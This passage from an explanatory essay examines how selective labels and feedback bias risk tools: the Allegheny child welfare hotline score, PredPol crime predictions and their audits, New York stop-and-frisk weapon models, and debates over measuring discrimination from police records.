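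Neither comparison shows that the smaller gap is fairer. If children in the extra Black families that the score would have flagged for investigation were in no more danger than children in the families screeners chose, the screeners corrected a fault in the score. But the screeners left some children in greater danger without an investigation if the score was right about those families. We can't tell which happened without knowing what investigators would have found in the referrals that screeners closed.

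### How overrides shape the next version

Every override also determines whether a case gets a label. A version of the tool trained on referrals made since August 2016 would learn to predict removal only from families that screeners investigated after seeing a score, a default, or both.

In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 high-scoring referrals, and 30 in each group would end in removal if the agency investigated them all. Screeners override the score to close the safest referrals, based on what they hear on the call, and never close one that would have ended in removal. They close more in group B, perhaps because they think that group's scores are too high.

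| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring referrals | 100 | 100 |
| Would end in removal if investigated | 30 | 30 |
| Closed by override | 20 | 40 |
| Investigated | 80 | 60 |
| Removal rate in the next training data | 37.5% | 50% |

If its data included something correlated with group membership, such as contact with the criminal courts, the next model would rate group B's high-scoring families as riskier. The better the screeners were at picking out safe families in group B, the higher that group's new scores would be. If they had closed referrals at random, both rates would have stayed at 30%, but some of the closed families would have needed a visit, and the training data would not have included them.

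At the low end of the scale, the default is to close a referral, so the agency learns whether the score was too low only if a screener investigates anyway. If screeners stopped doing that for some kind of family, the agency would have no outcomes from those families to correct the next model with. This problem is called a lack of overlap.

So it matters who overrides the score and when. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a case study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the score more closely than those of senior workers who had screened calls before the tool existed. Senior workers were also far more likely to investigate at the same score. Child welfare hotlines have high staff turnover, so overrides may become rarer as senior workers leave, which would reduce the evidence that could show where the score goes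 wrong. The 2020 study of the faulty scores raised the same concern, because many of its screeners had learned to read the records without a score.

The level of the score matters too. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing whether the government should intervene in a family. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. These were group discussions, whereas in Allegheny a hotline screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor approves it. But the same pattern could help explain, along with the default, why Allegheny's effects were concentrated among the highest scores. If so, labels in the middle of the range would depend mostly on what staff made of the allegation, while labels at the extremes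 would depend more on the previous version of the score.

The county has one safeguard against a stronger feedback loop. Investigators and caseworkers don't see the score and work in regional offices away from the screeners, so a high score can't directly influence whether they seek a removal. The score affects the label only by changing which families they visit.

A family's score can also affect its later scores without retraining, because the tool's inputs include the family's earlier dealings with the child protection system. If a high score leads to an investigation that finds nothing, that investigation may still become part of the history the tool uses when someone next calls about the family.

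## Audits of place-based crime predictions

Place-based crime prediction rates small areas of a city, whereas a hotline score rates a family that somebody has already reported. Police departments use the area ratings to decide where officers should patrol. The best-known system was PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed and released in 2011. Its maker renamed itself Geolitica in 2021.

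### How an unrecorded crime becomes no crime

Police departments that bought PredPol set up an automatic feed of their crime reports and chose which types of crime to predict, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). The software used only the type, place and time of each past incident. For each shift, it produced a map of 500-by-500-foot boxes where it predicted the chosen crimes were most likely. The company advised officers to spend their free time during the shift inside the boxes.

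Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give the formula that Los Angeles police tested. The expected rate of crime in box n at time t is:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the box's background rate, and the sum runs over the crimes already recorded there, at times tᵢ. Each crime raises the expected rate by θω, and the increase decays at rate ω. The developers adapted the idea from a model of earthquake aftershocks.

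Suppose the background rate in two boxes is 0.01 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. Each box had a burglary yesterday, but only one victim called the police. The model predicts a rate today of about 0.028 in that victim's box and 0.01 in the other. The software also estimates the background rates from past records, so over time it gives a lower rate to places where victims seldom call the police.

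Police records can omit or understate crimes even after a victim calls. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, cite reports that precinct commanders in New York went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints, and note that Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. Nobody has established whether PredPol received those records.

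Brian MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, told The Markup that the company's data were sound because victims report the crimes themselves. PredPol told departments to leave out drug offences and other crimes that depend on officers' discretion. But the data included incidents that officers had found, and The Markup identified four departments that used the software to predict drug crimes. One of them, in Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 such predictions. Its police chief did not remember any advice against predicting drug crimes, and MacDonald said that departments make their own decisions.

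### What became of the products

Geolitica was due to close at the end of 2023. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported that SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter, had hired Geolitica's engineers and was moving its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol product, ResourceRouter. SoundThinking said it had not bought any of Geolitica's crime prediction code. That statement does not cover what it did with HunchLab, a rival prediction product it had bought in 2018.

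PredPol has disappeared as a brand, but departments can still buy software that helps direct patrols. SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter Datasheet* (2023) advertises patrol management, including reports on where officers have the most effect on crime. The company still listed ResourceRouter on its website in 2026 (SoundThinking, 2026).

Many customers had left before the closure. Of the 13 departments that answered The Markup's questions in 2021, 11 had stopped using PredPol. Police in Decatur, Georgia, said they liked it and used it alongside officers' own knowledge.

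### Records from unlawful policing

Richardson and colleagues found 13 places where police had used or developed a predictive system during a period of corrupt, biased or unlawful policing documented by government investigators or courts. In nine of them, data from that period were available to the system, though the system may not have used them. The evidence for the other four was inconclusive. The study describes three of the 13 places in detail.

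The ACLU of Illinois reported in 2015 that police stops in Chicago were often unlawful and fell disproportionately on Black residents. Federal investigators later found a pattern of unconstitutional force, as well as false arrests that resulted from officers' inaccurate reports. During the same years, the police used the Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their risk of being a victim or an offender in a shooting. Most of its variables came from arrest records, so the predictions depended directly on the department's practices. The list gave a score to 56% of the city's Black men under 30. It rated people rather than places, and a review of documents can't show how much unlawful arrests changed anyone's score.

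In New Orleans, police records affected by misconduct probably fed into a predictive policing system, but this is unproven. Federal investigators reported in 2011 that the city's police made unlawful stops and arrests and failed to respond adequately to violence against women, which would have left crimes out of the records. In 2012 the city signed a contract with Palantir, a data analysis company. City officials' slides list police reports, emergency calls and cards about street encounters among the data the system used, and Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had corrected these data.

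They also point out that the system mostly singled out young Black men, the group that police had targeted, though they accept there may be other explanations. One is that the city described victims of violence in the same terms as perpetrators, and police have less influence over who gets shot than over whom they arrest. The city ended the contract in 2018.

Maricopa County, Arizona, is the only one of the three cases that involves PredPol. In 2013 a federal court found that the sheriff's office had made unconstitutional, racially biased traffic stops of Latino drivers. The sheriff had no predictive system, but the city of Mesa signed a three-year contract with PredPol in 2016. Mesa's police could see the sheriff's records through a regional data-sharing platform, but nobody has confirmed that Mesa passed any of those records to PredPol.

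PredPol did not use traffic stops as data, so the sheriff's stops would have affected it only if they produced crime reports. His office may have distorted the data more by discouraging reports. The Department of Justice found that distrust of the sheriff had made victims and witnesses less willing to come forward. If Latino residents reported fewer crimes as a result, their neighbourhoods would have looked safer than they were, and a system like PredPol would have sent them too few patrols.

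### Where the boxes fell

Critics had long predicted that PredPol would send officers mainly to poor, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The Markup (2021) and the technology site Gizmodo were able to check this because PredPol had left its predictions on an unsecured server, linked from a Los Angeles police web page. They analysed 5.9 million predictions sent to 38 US police and sheriff's departments between February 2018 and January 2021.

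The reporters matched each box to a census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people. They then compared the 5% of block groups that had the most predictions, and the 5% that had the fewest, to each department's whole area.

| Residents | Departments where their share was above average in the most targeted areas | Departments where it was above average in the least targeted areas |
|---|---|---|
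| Black | 25 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| Latino | 21 of 38 | 7 of 38 |
| White | 8 of 38 | 28 of 38 |

Households with incomes below $45,000 were over-represented in the most targeted areas in 27 of the 38 places, and those with incomes above $200,000 in eight. The pattern is clearest for white residents. The count for Latino residents, 21 of 38, is only slightly more than half.

Across all block groups, demographics correlated only weakly with the number of predictions. The median correlation was 0.16 for the Black share of residents, 0.14 for the Latino share, −0.26 for the white share and 0.27 for low-income households. The correlations may be weak partly because block groups are much larger than PredPol's boxes. In 66% of the 135 block groups whose populations had changed little since the 2010 census, the most targeted block had a higher Black or Latino share than the typical block. Ten departments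 did not fit the pattern, in some cases because the boxes covered shopping-centre car parks or main roads in richer, whiter areas.

MacDonald called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He said that one department had created too many shifts by mistake, which produced extra predictions. He also said that the files for at least 20 departments included test reports from after their contracts had ended. The Markup had already removed predictions from outside the contract dates. It kept the predictions from the extra shifts because the department had received them.

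He also said that the software had no information about who lived in an area, and that an area received more boxes because its residents reported more crime. Police data from Elgin, Illinois, suggest that reporting is only part of the explanation. PredPol made about 2,900 predictions over 29 months for one low-income housing complex there, compared with 154 for a mostly white area four miles away. Elgin's deputy police chief said that the data behind them included both emergency calls and incidents from the police's own work at the complex, where officers had made 121 arrests, some for trespassing.

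Differences in how often victims call the police may add to the gap. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that people earning at least $50,000 reported crimes 12% less often than people earning $25,000 or less. If two areas had 100 crimes each and victims in the poorer one reported 50, victims in the richer one would report 44. Because a department patrols only the boxes with the highest ratings, even this small difference would send it to the poorer area every day if it had time for only one.

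The Markup's findings show who lived where the software recommended patrols, but not whether those locations were wrong, because residents of the most targeted areas may well have suffered more crime. They also can't show how the predictions affected policing. In the 11 places that supplied arrest records, arrest rates in the areas PredPol targeted were the same on days with and without a prediction, but almost no department would say when its officers had followed one.

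### Plainfield, where police ignored the predictions

Patrols complicate any test of accuracy. If an officer visits a box and no crime follows, the prediction may have been wrong, or the officer may have deterred somebody. Data from Plainfield, New Jersey, largely avoid this problem because the police there bought the software but hardly used it. According to their logs, officers visited only 129 of 23,760 boxes, and officials said that even those visits were coincidences. The remaining boxes can be used to check the predictions against what happened without a directed patrol.

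The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared those 23,631 predictions with the city's crime reports from 25 February to 18 December 2018. A prediction counted as correct if somebody reported a crime of the predicted type, in the predicted shift, inside a slightly enlarged version of the box.

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
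| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Reported crimes that matched a prediction | 20 | 8 |
| Share of predictions that were correct | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Across all the types of crime it predicted, the software matched 34 of 336 reports, or 10%, and less than half a percent of its predictions were correct. The second figure is low partly because Plainfield received 80 boxes a day but had just over one crime of these types a day. Even if every crime had fallen in a separate box, only about 1.4% of the predictions would have been correct.

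The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than choosing locations at random. A rough calculation gives a more favorable result, at least for violent crime. The boxes for robbery and assault covered about 2% of the city's six square miles at any one time. Boxes placed at random would have matched about three of the 139 incidents, while the software matched 20. For burglary, random boxes would have matched about four of the 116 incidents, while the software matched eight.

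Random boxes are a very low standard, though, because any officer who knows a town can name its busiest blocks. Ana Lalley, Elgin's police chief, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers believed their own experience led them to similar predictions. The Plainfield data include no predictions by officers or analysts to compare with the software's.

It is also uncertain whether Plainfield's police ignored the software. Geolitica's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who said he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes and described a robbery ten feet from a prediction. A department captain told The Markup that he did not know of the robbery. If officers made visits that were not logged, they may have deterred a few of the predicted crimes, but that would hardly explain thousands of boxes with no matching crime. Geolitica did not respond to The Markup's findings.

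### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

Brantingham and colleagues studied a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, patrol officers received a map of the 20 boxes where either an algorithm or a police analyst predicted the highest risk of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The officers received one of the two maps at random and did not know that there were two kinds. According to Brantingham and colleagues, two of the three researchers were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

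The main trial found that crime fell by 7.4% when police spent an average amount of patrol time in the algorithm's boxes and by 3.5% when they spent the same amount in the analysts' boxes. The estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. The 2018 paper instead examines whether the algorithm changed who got arrested.

| Share of arrests on analyst days / algorithm days | Black | Latino | White |
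|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 12% / 11% | 69% / 69% | 20% / 20% |
| North Hollywood | 15% / 15% | 57% / 57% | 28% / 28% |
| Southwest | 66% / 67% | 30% / 30% | 4% / 3% |

The researchers found no significant difference (p = 0.70), and total arrests in each division hardly changed. But these figures include every arrest in the division, and only about 3% of arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days were inside the boxes. Even a large effect inside the boxes would barely show in the totals.

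Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled.

| | Arrests, analysts' boxes | Arrests, algorithm's boxes | Arrests per recorded crime, analysts' boxes | Arrests per recorded crime, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

The racial mix of these arrests did not change significantly either (p = 0.40), but there were few arrests. In Southwest, the Black share rose from 70% to 76%, with a rough 95% interval for the change of −4 to +17 percentage points. Across the three divisions, arrests of Black people inside the boxes rose from 82 to 182. Arrests of Black people on the blocks that the algorithm chose can therefore increase greatly even if the racial mix of arrests does not change.

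Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to extra crime, because the algorithm's boxes contained two to three times as many recorded crimes as the analysts' boxes. This is good evidence that the algorithm was better than the analysts at finding places with many crime reports. It also suggests that officers in the algorithm's boxes were not simply arresting more people per crime.

The trial is less useful for judging whether either set of boxes was in the right places. The analysts and the algorithm both relied on police information, so comparing them can't reveal a bias they shared. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't show whether arrests are themselves systemically biased. They also limit their conclusion to predictions built on reported property crimes, and say pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or discretionary crimes.

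Arrests can't show whether a box was a good choice for patrol, because patrols themselves produce many arrests, especially for drugs and weapons. If a patrol deters a robbery, there is no arrest to record, so a box without arrests may still have been a good choice.

Dividing arrests by recorded crimes can hide unequal policing. Suppose that two neighbourhoods have 200 crimes each, and that victims report 120 in one and 60 in the other. Police send twice as many patrols to the first and make 12 arrests there, against six in the second. The first neighbourhood has twice as many arrests for the same amount of crime, but the ratio is the same in both, at one arrest for every ten recorded crimes.

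### Checking predictions against police records

Tests of accuracy can also mislead when police records supply both the predictions and the results. Suppose two districts have 100 burglaries each, and victims report 60 in one and 30 in the other. System A sends two-thirds of its boxes to the first district. System B divides its boxes equally, which matches where the burglaries took place. If an auditor compares the boxes with the next month's reports, A will seem perfectly accurate and B will seem to send too many patrols to the second district.

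PredPol's founders faced this choice in practice. *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, by Mohler, Raje and colleagues, acknowledges that predictions built on biased arrests can amplify the bias. According to The Markup, their 2018 study estimated that the standard algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The researchers devised a version that distributed patrols more evenly, but it predicted later crime reports less accurately. MacDonald said the company did not adopt it because it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

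He may be right, but the accuracy test can't show it. The even version would score worse if it moved patrols away from crime, but also if it moved them towards crimes that nobody had reported. To tell these apart, the company would have needed a count of crimes that did not come from the police.

A poor result on a test against reported crime is more informative than a good one. PredPol's maker sold a forecast of reported crime, so the Plainfield figures count against the software by the company's own standard, though the company had warned Elgin that it might not work well in places with little crime. A good result would show that the software can predict where people will report crime next, which is useful for planning but leaves out unreported crime. The 2021 findings on race and income do not have this weakness, because The Markup only needed to count prediction boxes and residents.

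As in child welfare, hospital records could provide an independent count, here of people treated for stab and gunshot wounds. Victim surveys could provide one for burglary and theft if they reached enough households in each neighbourhood. Neither source would help much with drug possession or illegal weapons, which officers mostly discover themselves. For those crimes, the nearest thing to a check is a record of individual stops that includes the searches in which officers found nothing.

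## Stop and search records

New York City's police have recorded a very large number of individual stops. After each stop, an officer filled in a form with the time and place, the suspected crime, the reasons for suspicion, the person's race, sex and age, and whether the officer frisked or arrested the person or found a weapon. The form resembles the file on an investigated hotline referral. Nobody fills in a form for people officers see but don't stop, so the records can't show how many of them carried weapons.

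US law lets an officer stop someone on reasonable suspicion of a crime and frisk that person's outer clothing if the officer suspects a weapon. In 2013 a federal court ruled in *Floyd v. City of New York* that the city's stops violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

### Which stops find weapons

Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice?*, analysed 2.9 million stops from 2008 to 2012. They focused on the 760,502 stops for suspected criminal possession of a weapon, because the result shows directly whether the suspicion was right. They trained a model on 301,513 of these stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested it on 288,158 from 2011 and 2012. It used facts an officer could know before the stop, such as the place, the time, the person's appearance and the reasons for suspicion, along with how often nearby stops had found a weapon the year before. The model's AUC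 on the test stops was 0.83.

Officers found a weapon, usually a knife, in 3% of the test stops. In 43% of them, the model put the chance below 1%.

| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops that found a weapon | 2.5% | 3.6% | 11% |
| Stops with a chance below 1% | 49% | 34% | 19% |

Much of the racial gap comes from geography. Officers stopped people of every race on weaker grounds in high-crime areas, especially in public housing, and most residents of those areas were Black or Hispanic. But the model estimated that officers would have found weapons on 3.8% of white people stopped in the same recorded circumstances as the Black people stopped, compared with 2.5% of the Black people. This suggests that officers also needed less evidence to stop a Black person.

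The researchers then ranked the test stops by the predicted chance of finding a weapon. The top 6% of stops accounted for half of the weapons found, and the top 58% for 90%. Black people made up 61% of all these stops but 44% of the top 10%. An officer could come close to this ranking without a computer by giving three points for a suspicious object, one for a suspicious bulge and one for the sights or sounds of a crime, then comparing the total with a threshold for the area. Using that rule, officers would have found half of the weapons with 8% of the stops.

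Unrecorded information does little to weaken the claim that many stops had almost no chance of finding a weapon. Officers may have noticed things they didn't record on the form, so some of the 43% may have had a better chance than the model estimated. But the predicted rates closely matched the actual ones, so other stops in the group must have had a worse chance. Together, these roughly 124,000 stops found a weapon less than 1% of the time.

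A more serious gap is that, across stops of all kinds, officers frisked only 56% of the people they stopped. If an officer doesn't frisk someone, the form will usually show no weapon, so the model estimates the chance that a stop *finds* a weapon, which may be lower than the chance that the person has one. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of machine-learning benchmarks, reuses the records but describes the label as whether the pedestrian actually had a weapon. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) handles the gap more carefully. It trains a model only on people whom officers frisked, then applies it to about 1.1 million stops. That works if officers didn't use information missing from the records when they decided whom to frisk.

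Whether a 1% chance is too low to justify a stop is a legal question, and courts have not set a numerical threshold. Police could also argue that frequent stops deter people from carrying weapons, so more people might carry them if a department made only the top 6% of stops. Goel and colleagues accept that stops may deter, but reply that officers gave suspicion of a weapon as their reason, and that an effective tactic can still be unlawful.

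### Whom the model can't speak for

The model applies only to people whom officers stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon and then recorded. Goel and colleagues therefore propose that an officer first decide in the usual way whether to stop someone, and then make the stop only if the predicted chance of finding a weapon is high enough. If a department instead used the model to choose whom to stop, the predictions would probably be too high, because officers had already picked out the people in the records as the most suspicious, partly using information the records leave out.

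Officers may have left many stops unrecorded, and there is evidence that they used stock phrases to justify stops. They also wrote down their reasons after the stop, when they knew how it had turned out.

In the last four months of 2013, New York's officers made 3,985 weapon stops, 88% fewer than in the same months of 2012, and the share that found a weapon rose from 3% to 11%. The researchers estimated that if the model had chosen the same number of stops, 17% would have found weapons. They warn that the model would need updating as officers changed their behaviour.

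### Fair among the people stopped, unfair in the city

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, studied the use that the two-step rule avoids, in which a department trains a model on stop records and then uses it to choose whom to stop across the city. They assumed the department first adjusts the model for fairness, so that it wrongly flags the same share of innocent people in every racial group. If the department measures those shares on stop records, the adjusted model can still be unfair to the city's residents, which they call residual unfairness.

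In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 innocent members. In each group, 50 look very suspicious, 150 look somewhat suspicious and 800 don't look suspicious. Police stop few innocent people in group A and many in group B.

| Innocent people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped, very suspicious | 50 | 50 |
| Stopped, somewhat suspicious | 50 | 150 |
| Stopped, not suspicious | 0 | 200 |
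| **If the rule flags only very suspicious people** | | |
| Wrongly flagged, among those stopped | 50% | 12.5% |
| Wrongly flagged, in the whole city | 5% | 5% |
| **After adjustment to equal rates among those stopped** | | |
| Wrongly flagged, among those stopped | 50% | 50% |
| Wrongly flagged, in the whole city | 5% | 20% |

The unadjusted rule treats the two groups identically, but it looks biased against group A in the stop records. To equalise the rates, the department must also flag somewhat suspicious members of group B. The adjustment penalises group B because police had stopped so many of its members without good reason.

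In the example, the share of group A wrongly flagged is 45 points lower in the whole city than in the stop records. For group B, it is 30 points lower. The residual gap is the difference between these two drops, 15 points. Kallus and Zhou prove that an adjusted rule disadvantages group B if the drop is larger for A than for B at every threshold the rule might use. This happens when police give innocent members of A more benefit of the doubt than innocent members of B. If police had treated the two groups in the example alike, the drops would have been equal and there would have been no residual gap.

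To measure the gap, an analyst needs some information about people police didn't stop and must assume there is no hidden information. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on New York's weapon stops, adjusted it, and reweighted the stops to match the city's population by race and police precinct.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Among those stopped | Estimate for the city |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
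| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

A stricter adjustment also equalised the share of armed people the rule missed. It narrowed the widest gap from nine percentage points to seven, but still wrongly flagged 22% of innocent white Hispanic people and 15% of innocent white people.

The experiment supports the direction of the result better than its size. The reweighting corrects for where police stopped people and for the race of those they stopped, but it assumes that, within a precinct and racial group, residents police never stopped would give them the same reasons for suspicion as those they did stop. Few passers-by have a suspicious bulge under their clothes, so the true rates are probably far lower than those in the table, and the gaps between groups could be wider or narrower.

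### Can stop records hide discrimination?

Researchers also use stop records to study whether officers treat people differently by race after stopping them, for example by using force. The records leave out people who walked past an officer without being stopped, and nobody knows whether those people had weapons. But if officers report every use of force, they used none on those people, so the only information missing for a study of force is how many of them there were.

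Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that leaving these people out can hide discrimination, as an invented example shows.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| People officers see | 100 | 100 |
| People officers stop | 50 | 100 |
| People officers use force on | 10 | 15 |
| Force per recorded stop | 20% | 15% |
| Force per person seen | 10% | 15% |

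An analyst who had only the stop records would conclude that officers were gentler with Black people. But if officers saw both groups in the same circumstances, they would have let 50 of the Black people pass had they been white, and would have used force on 10 instead of 15. Let ρ be the share of stops of Black people that would not have happened to a white person, here one half. The effect of race on force, per stop of a Black person, is:

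(force rate for Black people stopped − force rate for white people stopped) + ρ × force rate for white people stopped

That is (15 − 20) + 0.5 × 20, or 5 points, where the records alone suggest −5.

The formula assumes that officers encounter Black and white people in the same circumstances, after controlling for recorded facts such as the precinct. It also assumes that officers never stop a white person they would have let pass if that person were Black. Knox and colleagues mention a possible exception, in which police suspect a white person of visiting a Black neighbourhood to buy drugs, but their results changed little when they excluded drug stops.

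They applied the method to about 5 million New York stops from 2003 to 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had analysed earlier. Officers had used force on Black and Hispanic people 779,894 times. A comparison that ignored discrimination in stopping implied that about 10% of those incidents would not have happened if the people stopped had been white. With ρ set at about a third, the estimate was 39%.

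The share of force that would not have been used on white people depends heavily on ρ, the share of stops that would not have happened to them. If ρ is 32%, none of the force in those stops would have been used on white people. If 90% of the force in the other 68% of stops would have happened anyway, the share is roughly 1 − 0.68 × 0.9, or 39%. It would be 19% if ρ were 10%, and 55% if ρ were 50%. The stop records are consistent with almost any value of ρ.

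Knox and colleagues took their value of 32% from an earlier study, which compared stops in each precinct with the previous year's arrests by race. They supported it with weapon rates that Goel and colleagues had estimated. If officers found weapons in 3.8% of the stops that white people would also have faced, then at least 34% of stops must have been extra to bring the average down to 2.5%, even if the extra stops turned up no weapons. Knox and colleagues regard 32% as cautious, since discrimination may have inflated the arrest figures for Black people. It could also be too high, because officers applied different standards in public housing and on the street within the same precinct, and a comparison by precinct would count part of that difference as racial.

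### When the records are enough

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, reply that researchers can often measure discrimination in a later decision even if an earlier one was discriminatory. Their main example is a prosecutor deciding from the file whether to charge an arrested person. The arrest may have been racist, but it happened before the prosecutor learned the person's race. A researcher can therefore ask whether the prosecutor would have decided differently if the file were the same but the person were of another race.

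The key condition, subset ignorability, is that among arrested people with the same recorded facts, race is unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide if the file described the person as Black or if it described them as white. In practice, the researcher needs data on nearly everything that influenced the prosecutor, but not on what influenced the police officer. Every kind of case must also include people of both races, a condition called overlap.

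In a simulation of discriminatory arrests followed by discriminatory charging, estimates of discrimination in charging were correct when they accounted for all the facts the prosecutor used, however discriminatory the arrests were. Estimates that left out the officer's report understated discrimination in charging.

Gaebler and colleagues then studied 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large US county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black people and 50% of the white people. After adjustment for the recorded facts, the rate for Black people was 0.8 percentage points lower than for white people, with a 95% interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. An unrecorded fact as important as the alleged offence could reverse the direction of this difference. They also point out that equal charging rates can carry over an unequal burden from arrests. Of the drug possession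 cases that prosecutors charged, 62% involved a Black person, far above the Black share of the county's population.

An early draft of the reply concluded that worries about this kind of selection "may be misplaced". Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) quoted the phrase in their rejoinder, *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*. They regard subset ignorability as a condition that would hold only by coincidence in police data. The later version of the reply is more guarded. It argues that selection is better understood as a problem of missing facts, and concedes that police use of force is a hard case because the same officer often makes both decisions.

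The invented example shows where the two sides differ. Of the 100 Black people whom officers stopped, 50 would have been stopped if they were white and 50 would not. The records are consistent with either of these accounts:

| | Force in the 50 stops white people would also have faced | Force in the 50 extra stops | Force per recorded stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers discriminate only in stopping | 10 | 5 | 15% |
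| Officers also discriminate in using force | 14 | 1 | 15% |

Knox and colleagues want to know how much force Black people suffer because of their race, which is five incidents in both rows. Gaebler and colleagues want to isolate the effect of race on the second decision. Officers used force on 20% of the white people they stopped, so for the first 50 stops that effect is zero in the upper row and eight percentage points in the lower one.

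Comparing force per stop can also overstate discrimination in the use of force. If people whom officers stopped for no good reason protested, and officers then used force on 15 of the extra 50, the rate for Black people would be 25%. That would look like discrimination even if officers would have reacted the same way to a protesting white person.

An analyst can tell these cases apart only if the records distinguish the two kinds of stop. Otherwise the comparison mixes them. Even with that distinction, the extra stops may have no white counterparts, in which case overlap fails and the analyst has to leave out the people with the strongest complaint. The officer who made the stop also records the facts on the form, and has a legal interest in justifying the stop. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) reports that adjusting for every recorded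 reason can understate unjustified disparities in New York's frisks.

The objection by Knox and colleagues is therefore stronger than the reply for force during street stops, where a single officer sees the person and acts within moments. The reply is more convincing for prosecutors, who work from a file that researchers can also read. Child protection is closer to prosecution because a screener and an investigator decide separately, but an investigator who visits a home learns much more than the file contains.

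### Counting the people police pass over

Both sides would learn more from data on people whom police didn't stop. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020) uses outside data on the racial mix of people who encounter police. Using a national survey of people whom police had stopped, it estimated that the risk of force in New York was about 29 times as high for Black people as for white people. That estimate is probably much too high, because Black people make up a larger share of New Yorkers than of Americans. Residents also poorly represent the people officers see, since police often stop people who live elsewhere.

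Emergency calls give a partial count of the occasions when police could have stopped someone. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (2024) linked New York's stops from 2018 to 2020 to about 19.5 million calls and found that 62% of the 34,009 stops followed a call. A member of the public made the first selection in those cases. The calls don't show whom officers saw but did not stop before making the other 38% of stops.

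Knox and colleagues propose using highway cameras to read the number plates of a random sample of passing cars. Researchers would link the plates to registration and police records to see which drivers officers stopped, searched or used force on. Because the cameras also record a car's speed and condition, the researchers would know most of what an officer could see before deciding whether to stop it. They could then estimate the effect of race on searches and force without guessing ρ, although shootings would be too rare to study this way. The cameras would not supply the missing labels for a model of weapon possession, because they can't show what was inside the cars officers didn't stop.

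## Simulations of patrols that learn from their own findings

When officers find a drug sale on patrol, their record of it can raise the predicted crime rate for that block and bring more patrols, which then find more drug sales. This feedback loop is hard to observe in a real city because nobody knows how much crime the records leave out. Researchers have mostly studied it by simulation, setting the true amount of crime themselves and measuring how far the predictions drift from it.

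### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, checked the police records of Oakland, California, against an estimate of drug crime that didn't come from the police. To make this estimate, they applied the results of the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to an artificial population that matched the city's demographic make-up, and estimated how many drug users lived in each square of a grid.

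By this estimate, drug users lived throughout the city, roughly in proportion to population, but police had made most of their drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents had low incomes and were not white. Those neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. It mostly flagged squares that the records already over-represented. Black residents would have come under targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated rates of drug use were about the same for all three groups.

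The simulation so far had no feedback, because the algorithm only read existing records. Lum and Isaac then added feedback by increasing the number of crimes recorded in each targeted square by 20% and including the extra crimes in the next day's prediction. The gap between predicted crime in targeted squares and elsewhere grew faster than it had without the extra crimes. The 20% was their assumption, and the direction of the result follows almost directly from it, because the algorithm does not adjust for where officers had been.

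PredPol's makers objected that the software relied on victims' reports and that they did not sell it for drug crime. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company's chief executive explained that officers can enforce drug laws selectively.

Some departments did use PredPol for drug crime, though. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist told San Francisco police that the software could predict drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum adds that the Oakland data included drug incidents that had not led to an arrest. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because they could compare the police records with a health survey.

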